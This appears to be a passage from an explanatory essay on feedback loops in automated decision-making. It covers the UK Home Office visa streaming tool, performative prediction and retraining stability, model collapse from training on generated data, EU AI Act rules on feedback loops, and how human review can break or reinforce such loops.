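The British Home Office's visa system had a feedback loop. From 2015 it used a "streaming tool" that rated applications red, amber or green to tell caseworkers how closely to examine them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that applicants automatically got a red rating if their nationality was on a certain list. A nationality could be listed if it had many "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as overstayed visas. Caseworkers refused red applications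 more often, so listing a nationality helped produce the refusals that kept it on the list.

Caseworkers reviewed every application, so this loop depended on human judgement. But officials had to justify approving a red application to a more senior officer, which made refusal easier. About 99.5 percent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 percent of red ones. That gap doesn't prove that the ratings influenced caseworkers, because the red applications may have been weaker. There is stronger evidence in a 2017 report, where the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

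The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants took the Home Office to court in 2020. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented the charity, reports in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) that the charity argued the loop made the tool irrational as well as discriminatory. The Home Office denied discrimination but suspended the tool from 7 August, before a judge could rule on either argument.

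The definition of an adverse event counted the Home Office's own decisions as evidence about applicants. A reviewer reading a single visa file would not have seen this fault, only a refusal with reasons attached. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it treated an earlier refusal as a sign that the taxi driver was a risky claimant.

### When retraining settles down

Developers often retrain a model because the world has changed, but the model itself may have caused some of that change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

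Suppose the agency predicts who will miss a deadline and sends those people extra forms to prove they are serious. In one group, 70 percent would miss the deadline without the forms. The forms make another 2 percent of the group late for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 percent. The first model predicts 70 percent, and 74 percent are late. The agency retrains the model to predict 74 percent, and 74.8 percent are late. After a few more rounds, the model predicts 75 percent, 75 percent are late, and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

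Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. In their notation, *D*(θ) is the data that people produce when the agency uses a model with weights θ. Retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss, or error, on the data from the last model:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of the average loss of θ on *D*(θₜ).

A model is stable if this step returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

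ε < γ/β.

- ε measures how strongly people react, that is, how far the data can move for a given change in the weights.
- γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best ones.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. In the deadline example, the gap falls by a factor of five every round, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

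If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the agency publishes a forecast of whether its office will be crowded. If it predicts a crowd, everybody stays away, so the retrained model predicts an empty office and everybody comes. The forecasts would alternate forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the guarantee requires all of the conditions. The loss of a large neural network doesn't satisfy the condition on γ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agency's model will settle, though it may well.

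Using older data can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on the last two rounds together guarantees convergence in more cases than training on the last round alone. The proof covers fewer cases with more than five rounds than with one.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. At the stable point in the example, the model is perfectly accurate, so reviewers who compared its predictions with the log would find nothing wrong. But the forms cause 5 of the 75 percentage points in the missed-deadline rate. The agency could prevent those missed deadlines by not sending the forms, but further retraining wouldn't reveal this.

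Perdomo and colleagues also define a performative optimum, the model with the lowest error after people have reacted to it, and prove that under certain conditions it lies close to every stable point. But the optimal prediction can be exaggerated. In the same example, it is 83 percent, although only 77 percent would then be late. The exaggeration lowers the average squared error because it makes more people late, and a group in which nearly everyone is late is easier to predict. Stability and optimality both concern the accuracy of predictions, so the agency has to decide separately what it wants to happen to claimants.

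### Training on a model's own output

Language models can enter a feedback loop even if their output never affects how people behave, because later models may train on text that earlier ones wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a decline over several generations, called model collapse. The models first lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output has little variety and hardly resembles that data.

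The simplest cause is sampling. Suppose each version of the agency's model generates 1,000 practice claims to train the next, and each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a foster carer. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that a batch contains no foster carers. The next version then has no examples of their claims to learn from, so neither it nor any later version can generate one. Other losses come from models too simple to represent the data or from training that doesn't find the best fit.

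Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, then training each new model on text generated by the previous one. Performance on real text got worse when they kept none of the original data. The decline was minor when they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into every round, though they also trained those models for twice as many passes through the data.

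The main reply is that developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of language models on simple children's stories. The error grew when the stories each model generated replaced the previous data, but it stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept the original stories and added each new batch.

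They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If the new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If all the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most an amount proportional to 1/*i*², because the new batch is a shrinking part of the whole. The sum of these amounts never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. They also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, where round *i* adds about 1/*i*. Relative to one round of training on real data, the errors come to roughly:

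| Rounds | Data replaced | Larger synthetic datasets | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | at most 1.6 |

So keeping the original data matters more than having a lot of data, but it didn't fully solve the problem in the experiments. Even with all the data kept, a series of models that generated faces slowly got worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. For the agency, the equivalent loss would be in how its system handles foster carers.

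Later work has mostly made collapse look slower and easier to avoid. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that models forget slowly in simple cases with many samples. For example, with 10,000 practice claims in a batch instead of 1,000, the chance of losing the foster carers in one round falls from 37 percent to less than 0.01 percent. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. Without them, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

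Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that several well-known forms of collapse are easy to avoid under realistic conditions. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) accepts that the extent of the problem is disputed but argues that it threatens communities with little data of their own. The two views are compatible, because a model can still perform well on average while losing what it learned about a small group.

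Reflective retraining is safer than the retraining in these experiments because reviewers correct the model's output before the next version learns from it. But the usual remedy for collapse, permanently keeping the original human data, would have preserved the discrimination at St George's, where that data consisted of the selectors' choices. The agency should therefore keep its old claims, which show the full variety of people who apply, and have reviewers judge them again before each use.

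### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that occur. Recital 155, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that monitoring after release is key to dealing with the risks of such systems in time.

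This may not cover the agency's model, whose weights stay fixed between versions. Read narrowly, the model doesn't continue to learn, because developers replace it with a new one every few months. A broader reading treats the whole cycle of use and retraining as a system that learns. That suits the purpose better, since the urn's feedback loop works the same way whether the agency updates its data every night or every quarter. Even so, a tool like the Home Office's might not be covered if officials updated its list of nationalities and the software itself learned nothing.

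### When review breaks a loop

Review can break a loop if it brings in information the system's own decisions didn't produce. An inspector who visits a random sample of claimants in both districts will find that the South has as much fraud as the North. A reviewer who reads the driver's yearly accounts gets information the model never had. But a reviewer who examines only the frauds already in the log, however carefully, will confirm that most of them were in the North.

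Targeted selection can also create a feedback loop. If the agency sends reviewers the claims that its model rates as risky, most of the errors and fraud they find will be among those claims, and the next model will rate similar claims as even riskier. This works like the urn example, with reviewers in place of the inspector. The agency's sampling weights can correct for this too.

Reviewers can also become part of the loop by learning from earlier verdicts. New staff study old cases, and the agency may train an AI reviewer on the growing repository of precedents. Suppose the first reviewers approve wrong refusals of self-employed people 12 percentage points more often than wrong refusals of other people. If each new group relied entirely on its predecessors' verdicts, the gap would stay at 12 points. If 90 percent of each group's judgement came from old verdicts and 10 percent from unbiased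 new evidence, the gap would still be about 7 points after five rounds. With an even split, it would fall below half a point. The agency needs precedents to keep verdicts consistent, but it also needs enough outside evidence to correct bad precedents.

As the model learns from the reviewers and the reviewers learn from past cases, the two will disagree less each year. That could mean that the model has improved or that the reviewers now share its mistakes. To find out which, the agency could keep a fixed set of a few hundred old claims and have appeal judges or other outsiders decide them without seeing any earlier verdict. Each new group of reviewers would judge the same claims before and after training. If training moved their decisions closer to the model's but further from the outsiders', the agency would know that the reviewers were learning the model's mistakes.
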